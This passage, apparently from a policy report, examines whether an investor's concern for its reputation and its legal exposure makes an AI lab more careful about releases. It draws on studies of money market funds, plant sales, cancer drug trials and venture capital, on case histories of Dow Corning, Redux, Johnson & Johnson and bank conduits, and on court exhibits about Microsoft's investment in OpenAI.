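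The effect would probably also vary between labs. In the chemical industry, it came from subsidiaries with weak finances. An AI start-up that is running out of cash resembles those subsidiaries, while a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars has much more to lose.

A 5% to 9% fall in AI labs' testing would also be hard to detect. Akey and Appel could find a change of that size in pollution because thousands of plants report their emissions in pounds every year. There are few AI labs, and no agency collects comparable figures on how much they test before a release.

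## Statistical studies of firms with a reputation to lose

Researchers who want to test whether fear for their reputations makes companies more careful need firms that face the same rules and temptations but have different amounts of other business to lose. US money market funds nearly met these conditions in 2007.

### Money market funds and their sponsors

A money market fund takes cash from companies and households, lends it for short periods, and promises to repay $1 a share on demand. Its sponsor, the financial institution that set it up, chooses what the fund buys and earns a percentage of the fund's assets in fees. The sponsor has no contractual duty to cover the fund's losses. But a sponsor that lets a fund fail may frighten clients away from its other funds, or from its bank.

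Until August 2007, sponsors of money market funds had little opportunity to take risks, because the riskiest debt that regulators let the funds hold paid at most 0.25 percentage points more than US government debt. The mortgage crisis then pushed the gap as high as 1.25 points. Kacperczyk and Schnabl (2013) calculated in *How Safe Are Money Market Funds?* that an extra 0.66 points of yield attracted enough new money to increase a fund's assets by 43% over a year, which gave sponsors a strong reason to buy riskier debt.

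Kacperczyk and Schnabl studied money funds sold to institutions. To measure what a sponsor stood to lose, they used the share of its mutual-fund assets held outside these funds. Fidelity managed $973 billion in January 2006, with only $59 billion in these funds, so its share was 94%. They also recorded whether the sponsor belonged to a conglomerate that included a bank or an insurer. Both measures date from well before the crisis, when nobody expected money funds to offer a chance to gamble, so sponsors had probably not arranged their other businesses with that in mind.

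Before August 2007, funds took similar risks whatever else their sponsors owned. Afterwards, funds took less risk if their sponsors had more other business. When the share of a sponsor's assets held elsewhere was 20 percentage points higher, its funds' risky holdings (net of safe ones) were 3.7 points lower, their loans were 2.3 days shorter on average, and their yields were 0.03 points lower. These differences are modest, at 15% to 19% of a standard deviation. Funds whose sponsors belonged to conglomerates yielded about 0.07 points less than other funds.

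The contrast was sharpest between two funds of about $25 billion each. Fidelity's fund hardly changed what it held. The Reserve Primary Fund, whose sponsor ran almost nothing else, raised the risky share of its holdings from zero to 60% and grew by 140% relative to the industry, compared with 40% for Fidelity's. By May 2008 it held $775 million of debt from the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Lehman went bankrupt that September, and the sponsor soon had to stop repaying investors because it couldn't cover the withdrawals. The overall results barely changed when Kacperczyk and Schnabl excluded Reserve.

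Reserve's behaviour is awkward for the view that a young AI lab will be careful because its whole business is at stake. Reserve's sponsor had its whole business at stake too. But a large sponsor can lose more money by losing a small part of a large business. Let G be the profit from taking the risk, p the chance that the fund fails, F the fund's value to its sponsor, B the value of the sponsor's other business, and s the share of that business a failure would destroy. The sponsor gains by taking the risk if

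G > p(F + sB).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a failure has a probability p of 5% and directly loses the sponsor F = 100. A sponsor with no other business expects to lose 5. A sponsor with other business worth 1,500, a tenth of which would leave after a failure (s = 10%), expects to lose 0.05 × (100 + 150) = 12.5. If the risk brings in 8, the small sponsor takes it and the large one refuses. An AI investor's reputational pass-through works like s. If using a separate name reduced s below 4%, the large sponsor would also take the risk.

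### Reputation or slow management

The caution of sponsors like Fidelity does not seem to come from employing more timid managers, who would also have made the sponsors' money funds for households safer. Many sponsors ran such funds, whose investors cared much less about yield, and risk in them did not clearly vary with the sponsor's other business. The link between other business and caution also does not seem to arise just because sponsors with more business elsewhere were richer and better able to rescue a fund. It remained when Kacperczyk and Schnabl looked only at stand-alone fund managers, which had little access to emergency money.

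The researchers had no records of internal decisions, so they could not rule out that conglomerates respond slowly to any opportunity. The same doubt applies to AI. If a large company holds back a chatbot and a small lab releases a similar one, the large company may be protecting its reputation, or it may just need more people to approve the launch.

This is the closest field test of the hypothesis. It shows that decision-makers with more to lose elsewhere took less risk, but because every sponsor controlled its own fund, it doesn't show what happens when a company with a lot to lose leaves the decision to someone else. A technology company with real power over a lab's releases is in roughly Fidelity's position. If it has no such power, the decision falls to a lab more like Reserve's sponsor, and the investor's concern for its own reputation can't do much to reduce the risk.

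After Lehman's failure, many sponsors paid to rescue funds they had no duty to support. Funds in conglomerates were 29 percentage points more likely to receive help than those of stand-alone managers. Some sponsors then tied their names more closely to their funds. Bank of America renamed its Columbia Cash Reserves fund Bank of America Cash Reserves. Sponsors with more business outside their funds appeared more likely to do this, though there were only eight name changes. An AI investor could similarly reassure a lab's customers by tying its name more closely to the lab, but it would then take more of the blame later.

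Other sponsors left the business. In the two years after a temporary government guarantee of the funds ended, conglomerates were 24 percentage points more likely than stand-alone managers to close a fund. If the companies with the most to lose leave a risky business, more of it may go to companies with less to lose.

### Selling polluting plants

Industrial companies often sell polluting plants to protect their reputations. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied 888 sales involving 1,105 such plants between 2000 and 2020. In a typical year, about 1.3% of the companies they followed sold a polluting plant. An environmental incident that drew public criticism or a fine roughly doubled that chance, but didn't make companies more likely to sell other assets.

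The buyers faced less public pressure. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the sellers to be privately owned and 5.1 points less likely to have an environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating. They were also somewhat more likely to have avoided recent environmental incidents and to have headquarters in a Republican county. The sellers seem to have wanted owners who would face less scrutiny. On average, the buyers had a lower probability of default than the sellers, so these sales do not look like attempts to leave pollution with judgment-proof firms, which researchers suspected in some of the studies of legal liability.

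Neither pollution nor efforts to reduce it clearly changed after the sales, and the sellers' remaining plants got no cleaner. Duchin and colleagues say their tests could detect a change of 2% to 3% of a standard deviation. But releases vary widely, with an average of 16,893 pounds per chemical and a median of 483, so even a change that small could matter at an ordinary plant.

The sellers' ESG scores still rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and their environmental scores by 0.27. They also became about 12 percentage points more likely to tell investors about environmental improvements. Their share prices rose more when they sold dirtier plants. That could reflect a better reputation, but the sellers also avoided most of their environmental enforcement costs, and share prices alone can't separate the two effects.

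Many sellers kept doing business with the plants' new owners. For each sale, Duchin and colleagues compared the real buyer with five other companies in its industry that had bought other businesses. A company chosen at random from these six would be the real buyer 17% of the time. An existing supply relationship or joint venture with the seller raised that chance by 34 percentage points. Sellers were also 7 percentage points more likely to start a new relationship with the real buyer than with the others. A seller could therefore remove a plant from its environmental record and still use what the plant made, much as a technology company can give up ownership of an AI product and keep a licence or cloud contract.

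These sales suggest that public pressure did little to clean up the plants and that companies could escape it by selling. They don't show that separation makes a business dirtier. Nobody can observe whether the sellers would have cleaned up if they had been unable to sell. A plant is sold with its equipment and production methods, while an AI lab makes a new release decision for each model, so a change of owner might matter more in AI.

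### Companies with only one drug

Cancer drug development is a closer parallel to release decisions, because a company must decide after each trial whether to continue. Phase I trials are small and mainly test safety. Phase II trials also look for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials can involve thousands of patients. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies with young ones that had annual revenues of $30 million or less and usually no drug on the market.

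| Company | Moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | Of those, moved to Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Mature | 63 of 139 (45%) | 22 of 63 (35%) |
| Young | 59 of 96 (61%) | 8 of 59 (14%) |
| Young, less than $30 million in cash | 28 of 55 (51%) | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| Young, more cash | 31 of 41 (76%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |

The young companies' drugs did worse in Phase II. Tumours shrank in about 6% of patients in the young companies' trials, compared with 12% in the mature companies' trials. Among the drugs that reached Phase II within two years, regulators eventually approved 8.5% of the young companies' drugs and 28.6% of the mature companies'.

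The young companies' drugs were about as novel as the mature companies', so the pursuit of bigger breakthroughs doesn't seem to justify their worse odds. Their drugs also earned less when they reached the market, although only seven did. Experience may explain part of the gap, since an older company may run better trials. *A Breath of Fresh Air?* (2009), a study of more than 3,000 drug projects, notes that companies also choose which drugs to advance for commercial reasons. A large company may therefore look more careful than it is if it drops promising drugs because their markets are too small.

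Guedj and Scharfstein blame a lack of alternatives. In their model, the manager of a young company starts a Phase II trial if

pX − I + b ≥ A,

where p is the chance of success, X the payoff from success, I the cost of the trial, and A what the company could get for the drug if it stopped. The extra term, b, is what the manager personally gains by keeping the project alive, such as a job that would disappear with it. If p is 20%, X is 100, I is 23 and A is zero, the trial loses 3 on average and shareholders would want to stop. A manager with a b of 5 goes ahead. Managers at a large company also like to keep their jobs, but they can stop one drug and move to another.

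A lack of reputation explains the results less well. Rich young companies with no products have about as little public reputation as poor ones, yet they were much more willing to continue. With more cash, they didn't have to persuade outsiders to pay for another trial. Disappointing trials are also common in cancer research and unlikely to cause a public scandal, so even a famous company has little reason to fear one.

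An AI lab with a single line of models may be just as reluctant to shelve one, however much it values its reputation. But cash could have a different effect, because releasing a model can earn a lab money, whereas starting another trial costs a drug company money. A lab short of cash may therefore rush a release, and a generous investor could give it time to wait.

The study also shows that a large partner may do little to restrain a small company. About 62% of the young companies' drugs were developed through some kind of alliance, often with a large drug company that paid for development in return for rights to sell the drug. These drugs were about as likely to move to Phase II as those the young companies developed alone. Guedj and Scharfstein also cite separate work by Guedj, which found that mature companies were more likely to advance a drug when developing it with a young company than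 when working alone. The partners' expertise and financial stake do not seem to have made the decisions stricter.

### When investors pay for a scandal

Venture capitalists offer a direct test of whether blame reaches an investor, because they fund young companies and are supposed to monitor them. In *Disciplining delegated monitors*, Tian, Udell and Yu (2016) found that when venture capitalists failed to prevent fraud at companies they took public, the fraud damaged their later dealings with the institutions that supply their money, other venture capitalists, and the banks that sell new shares. These venture capitalists also had more trouble taking other companies public.

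These partners had reason to react because they rely on a venture capitalist to check companies before they put in their own money, and a fraud suggests that the venture capitalist checks badly. Microsoft's and Amazon's customers buy software, computing power and household goods, and few of them rely on either company to supervise an AI lab. A large technology company may therefore lose less than a venture capitalist when a company it funds misbehaves.

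Even in venture capital, reputation provides incomplete discipline. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) collected fraud cases at 654 US start-ups with venture funding. Founders who had committed fraud started new venture-backed companies as readily as other founders. This finding concerns the founders' reputations rather than their investors', but it means some investors were willing to fund people with a record of fraud. Fraud was more common where contracts favoured founders and where the first funding came in a hot market.

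Investors also care about their reputation among founders, and this can make them less careful. Aran and Packin (2025), in *Due Diligence Dilemma*, argue that venture capitalists rush their due diligence and rely on one another's so that founders will see them as friendly. When investors compete to fund an AI lab, one that demands outside testing or a veto over releases could lose the deal to a less demanding one.

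### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

A company's reputation is worth money because people choose whether to deal with the company. Customers who learn that a product may hurt them can leave or demand a lower price out of self-interest. A stranger living downstream from a factory has no purchases to withdraw, so the company loses business over the stranger's injury only if customers, staff or investors act on the stranger's behalf or take the injury as a sign that they could be next.

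*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the fall in market value of companies that had broken environmental rules with their legal costs, including fines, damages and clean-up. If a company's shares lost $100 million in value and its legal costs came to $60 million, the other $40 million could be due to a worse reputation. In practice the two amounts were similar, which left little or no reputational penalty, possibly because the victims of pollution were usually not the companies' customers.

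This method can miss a reputational loss if shareholders underestimate the fines when the news breaks. The study also predates the recent growth of ESG ratings, and the plant sales suggest that companies now see some value in looking clean. But sellers earned better ratings without reducing pollution, so pressure from ratings may not have done much for strangers affected by the pollution.

Money market funds fit the same explanation, because a failed fund hurts the sponsor's own customers. But customers were poor at spotting the danger in advance. Before the failure, they moved money towards higher yields whether or not the sponsor had other business to protect. During the panic, they withdrew less from funds whose sponsors had more business elsewhere. Even so, they took more than $172 billion out of money funds within a week, and some of that came from funds that had been careful.

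AI can harm both a lab's customers and other people. A chatbot that invents court cases for a law firm or leaks a client's files hurts a paying customer. But someone who loses their savings to a voice-cloning scam, or a hospital that criminals attack with a model's help, may never have dealt with the lab. The feature that hurts them may even attract users. A lab that responds mainly to its customers would therefore work hard on reliability and privacy but do less to prevent misuse against other people.

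The difference between harm to customers and harm to strangers also matters for investors. An investor that sells a lab's model to its own cloud customers has a strong reason to care about faults that hurt them, even if it owns few of the lab's shares. Harm to strangers is more likely to affect the investor through regulators, employees or courts. Keeping the investor's name off the product may make little difference to caution about these harms, because an in-house developer would not have lost many customers over them either. Separation is more likely to weaken caution about them by reducing the investor's legal liability.

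## Case histories from drug companies and banks

The internal records that companies must hand over in lawsuits and bankruptcies sometimes show who knew about a danger, who could have stopped the sale and who paid in the end. Statistics on hundreds of firms can't show this.

### One implant maker, two owners

Dow Chemical and the glassmaker Corning set up Dow Corning in 1943 to find uses for silicones, a family of synthetic materials. Each owned half the shares and held four of the ten board seats at first, and later five of fifteen. Neither owner ever made breast implants. According to the Sixth Circuit's *In re Dow Corning Corporation* (2002), Dow Corning began clinical trials of silicone breast implants in 1962 and went on to supply almost half the market.

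Dow Corning decided what to sell, but it relied heavily on Dow Chemical to find out whether its silicones were safe. The Nevada Supreme Court's *Dow Chemical Co. v. Mahlum* (1998) recounts that Dow Corning had no toxicology laboratory until 1968, six years after it first sold implants. Dow Chemical's chief toxicologist, V.K. Rowe, advised Dow Corning without pay for decades. He recommended tests, interpreted results and designed some of the studies that outside laboratories ran.

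A 1956 study, co-written by a Dow Chemical employee, found that a silicone fluid given to rats and dogs had travelled to all their major organs, including the brain. The fluid was chemically equivalent to the one in Dow Corning's later implants. In 1970 a Dow Chemical pathologist found that the implant fluid itself had spread to rats' bone marrow, and that some of the females had lighter brains. The companies shared neither finding with doctors or other scientists. By then Dow Chemical was also earning money from the implants through its Italian subsidiary, Lepetit, which sold them outside the United States.

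In the 1980s some medical studies suggested that silicone gel might cause autoimmune diseases. US regulators halted most implant sales in 1992, and tens of thousands of women sued Dow Corning and its owners. In January 1994 Dow Corning estimated its total costs at $1.24 billion and expected insurers to pay about half, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dow Corning Expecting $1.24-Billion Implant Tab* (1994). Later that year a court approved a $4.225 billion settlement with the implant industry. The settlement collapsed when hundreds of thousands more women than expected filed claims, and Dow Corning went bankrupt in May 1995.

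### How Dow Chemical became liable

Charlotte Mahlum received two Dow Corning implants in 1985, and one ruptured in 1993. Because Dow Corning was bankrupt, she and her husband went to trial against Dow Chemical alone. They had abandoned any attempt to pierce the corporate veil, so they had to show that Dow Chemical itself had done something wrong. The jury awarded them about $4.2 million in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. The Spokesman-Review reported that this was the first case in which Dow Chemical was found solely liable for Dow Corning's implants.

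The Nevada Supreme Court threw out the jury's fraud findings, along with the punitive damages. Dow Chemical had better toxicologists than the company that sold Mahlum her implants, but it had no dealings with her, so knowing more about silicone did not by itself oblige it to warn her. Its separation from the seller had therefore removed an important legal duty. By the same reasoning, an investor whose researchers find a dangerous ability in a lab's model might have no duty to tell the lab's users.

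Dow Chemical still lost, because it had taken on safety work and, in the court's view, done it carelessly. The court reasoned that once Dow Chemical started testing the fluid, it should have carried out long-term studies or told Dow Corning that someone needed to. The majority also said that Dow Chemical should have used its influence to stop sales until the long-term effects were known. The justices had found no instance of Dow Corning disobeying Dow Chemical's instructions.

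Dow Chemical could also have threatened to take back its name. In 1975 it had formally licensed the "Dow" trademark to Dow Corning, in return for the right to inspect Dow Corning's factories and reject products sold under the mark. US trademark law encourages such terms, because an owner that doesn't control the quality of goods sold under its mark can lose the mark. The court said the agreement alone could not make Dow Chemical liable, but counted it as evidence of involvement. An investor that licensed its trademark to an AI lab would also have to keep some control over quality, and victims could later cite that control as evidence of its involvement.

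Two of the justices would have cleared Dow Chemical completely. Their dissent argued that a company that had tested one ingredient would now have an "everlasting duty" to supervise every product made with it. Courts in New York had already rejected similar claims. So had the California Supreme Court in *Artiglio v. Corning Inc* (1998), where it considered much of the same research and decided that Dow Chemical could not have foreseen harm to the patients when it did the work. But a Houston court had held Dow Chemical liable for 20% of a $5.2 million award, according to Clinica's *Dow Chemical liable for first time in breast implant suit*. An investor that had read all the case law in advance could not have known whether testing a lab's product would make it liable.

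Corning had the same shareholding and the same number of directors as Dow Chemical but had not supplied the toxicology research. The federal judge handling the implant cases first dismissed the claims against both owners, then in 1995 reinstated only those against Dow Chemical. Few real cases are likely to show the legal penalty for oversight so clearly.

### Who paid

Dow Corning's bankruptcy plan created a $2.35 billion fund, mainly for women with implants. In return, the plan ended the claims against its two owners, Dow Chemical and Corning, which had faced more than 14,000 cases between them. An appeals court wanted better evidence that the owners had earned this protection. *In re Dow Corning Corporation*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes what they gave up.

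Most of the money was to come from Dow Corning's future earnings and its insurers. The owners mainly gave up profits that the company might otherwise have paid them. They also agreed to lend the company up to $300 million on easy terms. Dow Chemical gave up its claim to at least three-quarters of the insurance it shared with Dow Corning, which was worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

A group of women from Nevada objected that the profits did not belong to the owners, because a bankrupt company's creditors are paid before its shareholders. The judge disagreed. She reasoned that without a deal, the owners could have kept disputing that silicone caused disease, and the claims might have turned out to be worth much less. But if the women were right about what their claims were worth, the owners mostly gave up an investment they had already lost. Limited liability would then have largely protected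 them, even though Dow Chemical had lost in court in Nevada.

An AI investor could not count on the same deal today. In a 2024 case about the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, the US Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy plan can't cancel claims against a company or person outside the bankruptcy unless the claimants agree (quoted in the American College of Bankruptcy's *Third-Party Liability Releases After Purdue Pharma*). Victims with a direct claim against an investor could therefore refuse to settle and sue it, even if the lab went bankrupt.

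Dow Chemical's reputation suffered partly because it shared a name with Dow Corning. When Dow Corning offered to settle in 1993, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Dow Proposes $4.75 Billion to Settle Breast Implant Suits* (1993). The Sixth Circuit's judges also shortened Dow Corning to "Dow" in their opinion. The abbreviation left out Corning, the other company in the name, and so spared it the association. These records contain no measurement of how much business Dow Chemical lost because of the confusion, if any.

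### Did the implants cause disease?

On 2 December 1998 a court-appointed scientific panel reported no proven link between breast implants and disease, according to LibreTexts' *Bankruptcy of Dow Corning*. Four weeks later the Nevada Supreme Court upheld Mahlum's compensation anyway. It acknowledged the scientific controversy but said she didn't have to wait for scientists to agree. The jury only had to find it more likely than not that the implants had made her ill, and three doctors had testified that they had.

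The year before, in CNN Money's *Dow Corning in shakeup* (1997), Dow Corning's president had accepted that implants could cause local complications but said that they posed "no substantially increased risk of disease". If he and the panel were right, the case is a poor example of separation leading to a disastrous product. It does show that an investor can pay for diseases its company's product may not have caused. An investor that expects to pay whether or not a product is dangerous has less reason to test it.

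The science doesn't settle whether the companies were careful. They sold a permanent implant for years without good long-term studies, and they couldn't have known in 1962 how the evidence would turn out. But the separation may have had little to do with the thin testing. Other companies, with other owners, sold about half the implants, and the US Food and Drug Administration did not regulate medical devices when Dow Corning entered the market. The lack of regulation alone could explain it.

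### A diet pill with a large partner

Interneuron, a small Massachusetts company, held the US rights to the diet pill Redux and won approval for it in 1996. American Home Products, a much larger company, did most of the selling through its Wyeth-Ayerst division. In September 1997 the companies withdrew Redux after doctors linked it and an older, closely related drug called Pondimin to damaged heart valves.

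Interneuron was far too small to pay claims on that scale. American Home Products agreed to a $3.75 billion national settlement in 1999, and its costs later rose well beyond that. It had left the rights and the regulatory application with Interneuron, but this gave it little protection because its own sales staff had promoted the pills to doctors. A technology company that sells a lab's model to its own cloud customers is in a similar position.

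The total cost doesn't separate out what Redux alone would have cost American Home Products, because the settlement also covered Pondimin, an older drug that the company sold itself, without a small partner. There is also little sign that using a partner for Redux made the company less careful, since it ran into the same problem with Pondimin.

### Johnson & Johnson's talc companies

Johnson & Johnson tried to separate itself from a product after the lawsuits had begun. Tens of thousands of people claimed that asbestos in its talcum powder had given them cancer, which the company denied. In October 2021 it used a manoeuvre that lawyers call the "Texas two-step". It divided its consumer-products subsidiary in two under a Texas law. One new company took the business, and the other, LTL Management, took the talc claims and filed for bankruptcy two days later.

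Johnson & Johnson promised LTL funding worth about $61.5 billion, because claimants could have accused the group of a fraudulent transfer if LTL had started with nothing. In January 2023 a federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy because a company with that much support was not in financial distress. A second attempt failed that July. In September 2024 another subsidiary, Red River Talc, filed for bankruptcy in Texas, and a judge rejected its plan in March 2025. Johnson & Johnson then said it would return to fighting the claims in the ordinary courts.

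The two-step can't have made Johnson & Johnson less careful when it sold the powder, because the company came up with the plan decades later. If the plan had worked, though, other companies would have learned that they could wait until a product went wrong before separating themselves from it. That would weaken caution about in-house products too, including AI models that a large company builds and releases under its own name.

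### Assets that came back to the banks

Before 2007, banks set up separate companies, called conduits and structured investment vehicles (SIVs), to hold loans and bonds. A vehicle borrowed from investors for a few weeks or months at a time and bought assets, such as mortgage debt, that would take years to pay off. As long as investors kept renewing their loans, the vehicle earned more interest than it paid. The bank chose or oversaw the assets and collected fees.

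Assets held in a conduit stayed off the bank's balance sheet, so the bank needed less shareholders' money to cover losses. A bank that had to fund 8% of its lending with shareholders' money would need $800 million for $10 billion of loans. If a conduit held the loans, and regulators counted the bank's guarantee at only a tenth of the loans' value, the bank would need $80 million, though it could still lose almost as much as before.

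Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) showed in *Securitization without risk transfer* that banks put $1.3 trillion of assets into conduits and explicitly guaranteed them. They concluded that avoiding capital rules was an important motive, because banks with less capital made more use of guarantees designed for that purpose. When investors stopped renewing their loans to the conduits in 2007, the losses stayed with the banks. In a 2012 version of the study, Acharya and colleagues also reported that the share prices of banks with more exposure to conduits did worse.

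Regulators treated the conduits as separate from the banks, but the banks were still exposed to the losses. The banks had promised in writing to pay, so they can't have believed that the conduits removed the risk. They may just have thought that the assets were safe. The closest AI equivalent is an investor that guarantees a lab's debts or agrees to pay its legal costs, rather than one that only owns shares.

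Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) usually had weaker guarantees. Citigroup, which managed several, told shareholders in the autumn of 2007 that it had no contractual duty to support them. That December it took them and their assets of about $49 billion onto its balance sheet anyway. Rating agencies were threatening to downgrade the SIVs' debt, and Citigroup would have had to explain to investors, many of them its own clients, why it had let vehicles it managed collapse. A year later, sponsors of money market funds also supported their funds without being obliged to.

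### Predicting a rescue

Bank supervisors wanted to know about such rescues in advance. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, published its *Final guidelines on identification and management of step-in risk* in 2017. Step-in risk is the risk that a bank will support a separate entity in trouble when no contract requires it to, or will give more help than the contract requires. It might do so mainly to protect its reputation.

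Each bank lists the entities it sponsors, invests in or is otherwise exposed to. It can leave out those too small to matter and those that the law forbids it to rescue. It then checks the rest for eleven signs that it might rescue them, estimates what a rescue would cost and reports to its supervisor. The Basel Committee's current text, *Step-in risk* (2026), describes the signs in detail.

| Sign | What makes a rescue more likely |
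|---|---|
| Sponsorship | The bank fully backs the entity, or partly backs it and helps make its decisions |
| Influence | The bank has real influence over management with less than half the shares, or can appoint directors with none |
| Implied support | Investors accept a low return because they expect the bank to help |
| Structure and debt | The entity has borrowed heavily, or someone controls it by means other than votes |
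| Danger of a run | Investors can demand their money faster than the entity can sell its assets |
| Transparency | Investors can't see the risks they are taking |
| Accounting | The bank's accounts already disclose close ties or possible liabilities |
| Suitability | The entity's risks don't suit the people who invested in it |
| Branding | The entity carries the bank's name and shares its customers |
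| History | Banks have rescued this kind of entity before |
| Regulation | Few rules limit the bank's ability to help |

The guidelines don't combine the signs into a score, and one sign can be enough. They also impose no automatic requirement. Depending on the case, a bank might have to treat the entity as part of itself, hold extra capital or include a rescue in its stress tests. After a bank has rescued an entity, a supervisor can also raise the bank's capital requirement as a penalty, to discourage others.

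These rules don't apply to technology companies. Even banks can usually leave ordinary commercial businesses out of the exercise, unless a business provides a critical service the bank couldn't replace quickly. Some AI investors have built their own products on a lab's model, so they might similarly rescue the lab to keep those products running, even if the public had never associated them with it.

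Of the eleven signs, influence and branding are the easiest to apply to AI. The committee sets the test for influence well below legal control, so a company with 27% or 49% of a lab could meet it. On branding, the committee treats a bank that puts one name on everything as having more reason to mount a rescue than one that runs separate brands and keeps its own name in the background. An investor could use the same list to make its separation from a lab more convincing.

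The committee acknowledges a drawback to making step-in risk public. If a bank discloses that it might rescue an entity, investors may start to rely on a rescue. The same could happen with a lab. In the testing example, the lab worth $1,500 million chooses to pay $40 million for tests. Suppose its managers think there is a 40% chance that a rich investor, concerned for its own reputation, would save the lab after a disaster with its value intact. Testing then saves them only 0.04 × 1,500 × 0.6 = $36 million, which is less than the tests cost, so they stop testing.

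### What the larger company expected

| Case | Structure | Who controlled the risky decision | Who paid | Whose name suffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants | Equal joint venture | Dow Corning, with safety advice from Dow Chemical | Dow Corning and insurers, so the owners lost future profits; Dow Chemical also lost in court | Dow Corning's, and Dow Chemical's by association |
| Redux | Small company with a large marketing partner | Both companies | Mostly American Home Products | Mostly American Home Products' |
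| Talc | New subsidiaries set up after the claims | Johnson & Johnson's group, before the split | Johnson & Johnson's group | Johnson & Johnson's |
| Conduits | Vehicles with bank guarantees | The sponsoring banks | The banks | The banks' |
| Citigroup's SIVs | Vehicles without full guarantees | Citigroup as manager | Citigroup took on the assets | Citigroup's |

Dow Chemical's legal trouble came from its tests, and American Home Products' came from its sales. The banks' trouble came from their guarantees or their fear of a scandal. None of these companies had to pay just because it owned shares. An investor that holds non-voting shares, does no safety work and keeps its name off the product has much less in common with them than the word "separation" suggests, and looks more like Corning.

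A company that eventually pays for a disaster may still have been less careful beforehand because it didn't expect to pay. If the investor with 49% of a lab worth $500 million ignores its reputation, testing costs it $9.8 million more than it saves. But the investor might also expect, with probability b, that a disaster would force it to spend $1,000 million compensating victims to protect its own name. Testing then saves it a further 0.04 × $1,000 million × b, or $40 million × b, so it wants the tests only if b is above about 0.25. An investor that puts b at 10% will let the lab skip them, even if the true probability is 50% and it later pays in full.

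Citigroup's SIVs fit this pattern best, since the bank said it had no duty to support them and then supported them within months. But nobody has shown that its managers would have chosen safer assets if they had expected to take them back. Banks also lost heavily on mortgage debt they kept on their own balance sheets. The implant records show what Dow Chemical's scientists knew, but not whether its directors had considered who would be sued.

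These cases are famous partly because the larger company ended up paying. When victims sue a bankrupt firm and recover little, there may be no appeal or landmark judgment for historians to find. A bank's decision to let a small vehicle fail may also go unrecorded if its clients hardly notice. Nobody has counted such cases, so the five in the table can't show how often separation works. If it usually does, investors who rely on it are making a reasonable bet, and a few well-known failures will not be enough to make them more careful.

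## Court exhibits and reporting on Microsoft and OpenAI

Outsiders rarely learn what an investor in an AI lab knew, asked for or could have stopped. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is a partial exception, because Elon Musk sued both companies. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it roughly $40 million, accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission and accused Microsoft of helping. The suit made emails, text messages and sworn testimony public, and the technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the documents.

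Musk's lawyers picked these exhibits to support his case. The text messages are good evidence that people sent them, but the lawyers had no reason to file any email in which a Microsoft executive urged OpenAI to hold back a model for more testing. The exhibits are therefore better evidence that Microsoft had influence than of how it usually used that influence.

### Why Microsoft invested

| Date | Terms |
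|---|---|
| 2016 | $50 million of cloud computing over three years, which OpenAI's Sam Altman called a donation |
| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option on a second billion, in return for exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion more, which Microsoft did not disclose until January 2023 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion |
| October 2025 | A 27% stake with no cap on returns; OpenAI commits to buying $250 billion of cloud services |
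| By May 2026 | Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and any cloud company may offer OpenAI's products |

In 2016 Microsoft hoped to improve its image through OpenAI. An internal slide deck predicted a "halo effect" for its cloud service, Azure, and noted that a nonprofit had no need to earn a return. By 2019 Microsoft executives feared falling behind Google. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, but Nadella and Scott preferred OpenAI because they thought its work on large language models was more promising.

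At the 2026 trial, Nadella said that Microsoft couldn't build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so the investment took scarce computing power away from Microsoft's own AI teams, GeekWire reported. None of these motives involves avoiding blame. But Microsoft gave up part of its in-house alternative, which makes it a good real example of the investor in the economic models.

### A cap that hardly constrained anyone

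In July 2019, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told colleagues that OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also expected that, if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure cloud revenue, which the cap did not limit, than from any capped return on its investment.

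A profit cap can make investors more cautious only if they have a realistic chance of reaching it. In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the company's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion, about seven times the money. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the figure a goal. Nadella confirmed the figure in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

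A footnote in the memo specified a 20% annual increase from 2025, which would turn $92 billion into about $191 billion after four years. If the increase applied to the cap, as seems likely, it reduced the pressure to hurry that a fixed cap creates.

### What Microsoft could block

According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, the capped-profit partnership needed its investors' approval for "Major Decisions", which included changes to its structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Votes depended on how much each investor had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85%, which gave it an effective veto. If its $1 billion made up that 85%, the other investors had put in about $180 million between them.

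These powers concerned the company's structure rather than its models, but one affected a safety promise. OpenAI's charter said that if a responsible rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on this clause. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had put preserving it at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman had agreed. As the Microsoft deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman told the magazine he did not remember their argument about it.

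The provision let a company that stood to profit from OpenAI's success stop OpenAI from merging with a competitor that was ahead. It did not cancel the promise, because a merger is only one way to help a rival.

### No board seat, but a say over directors

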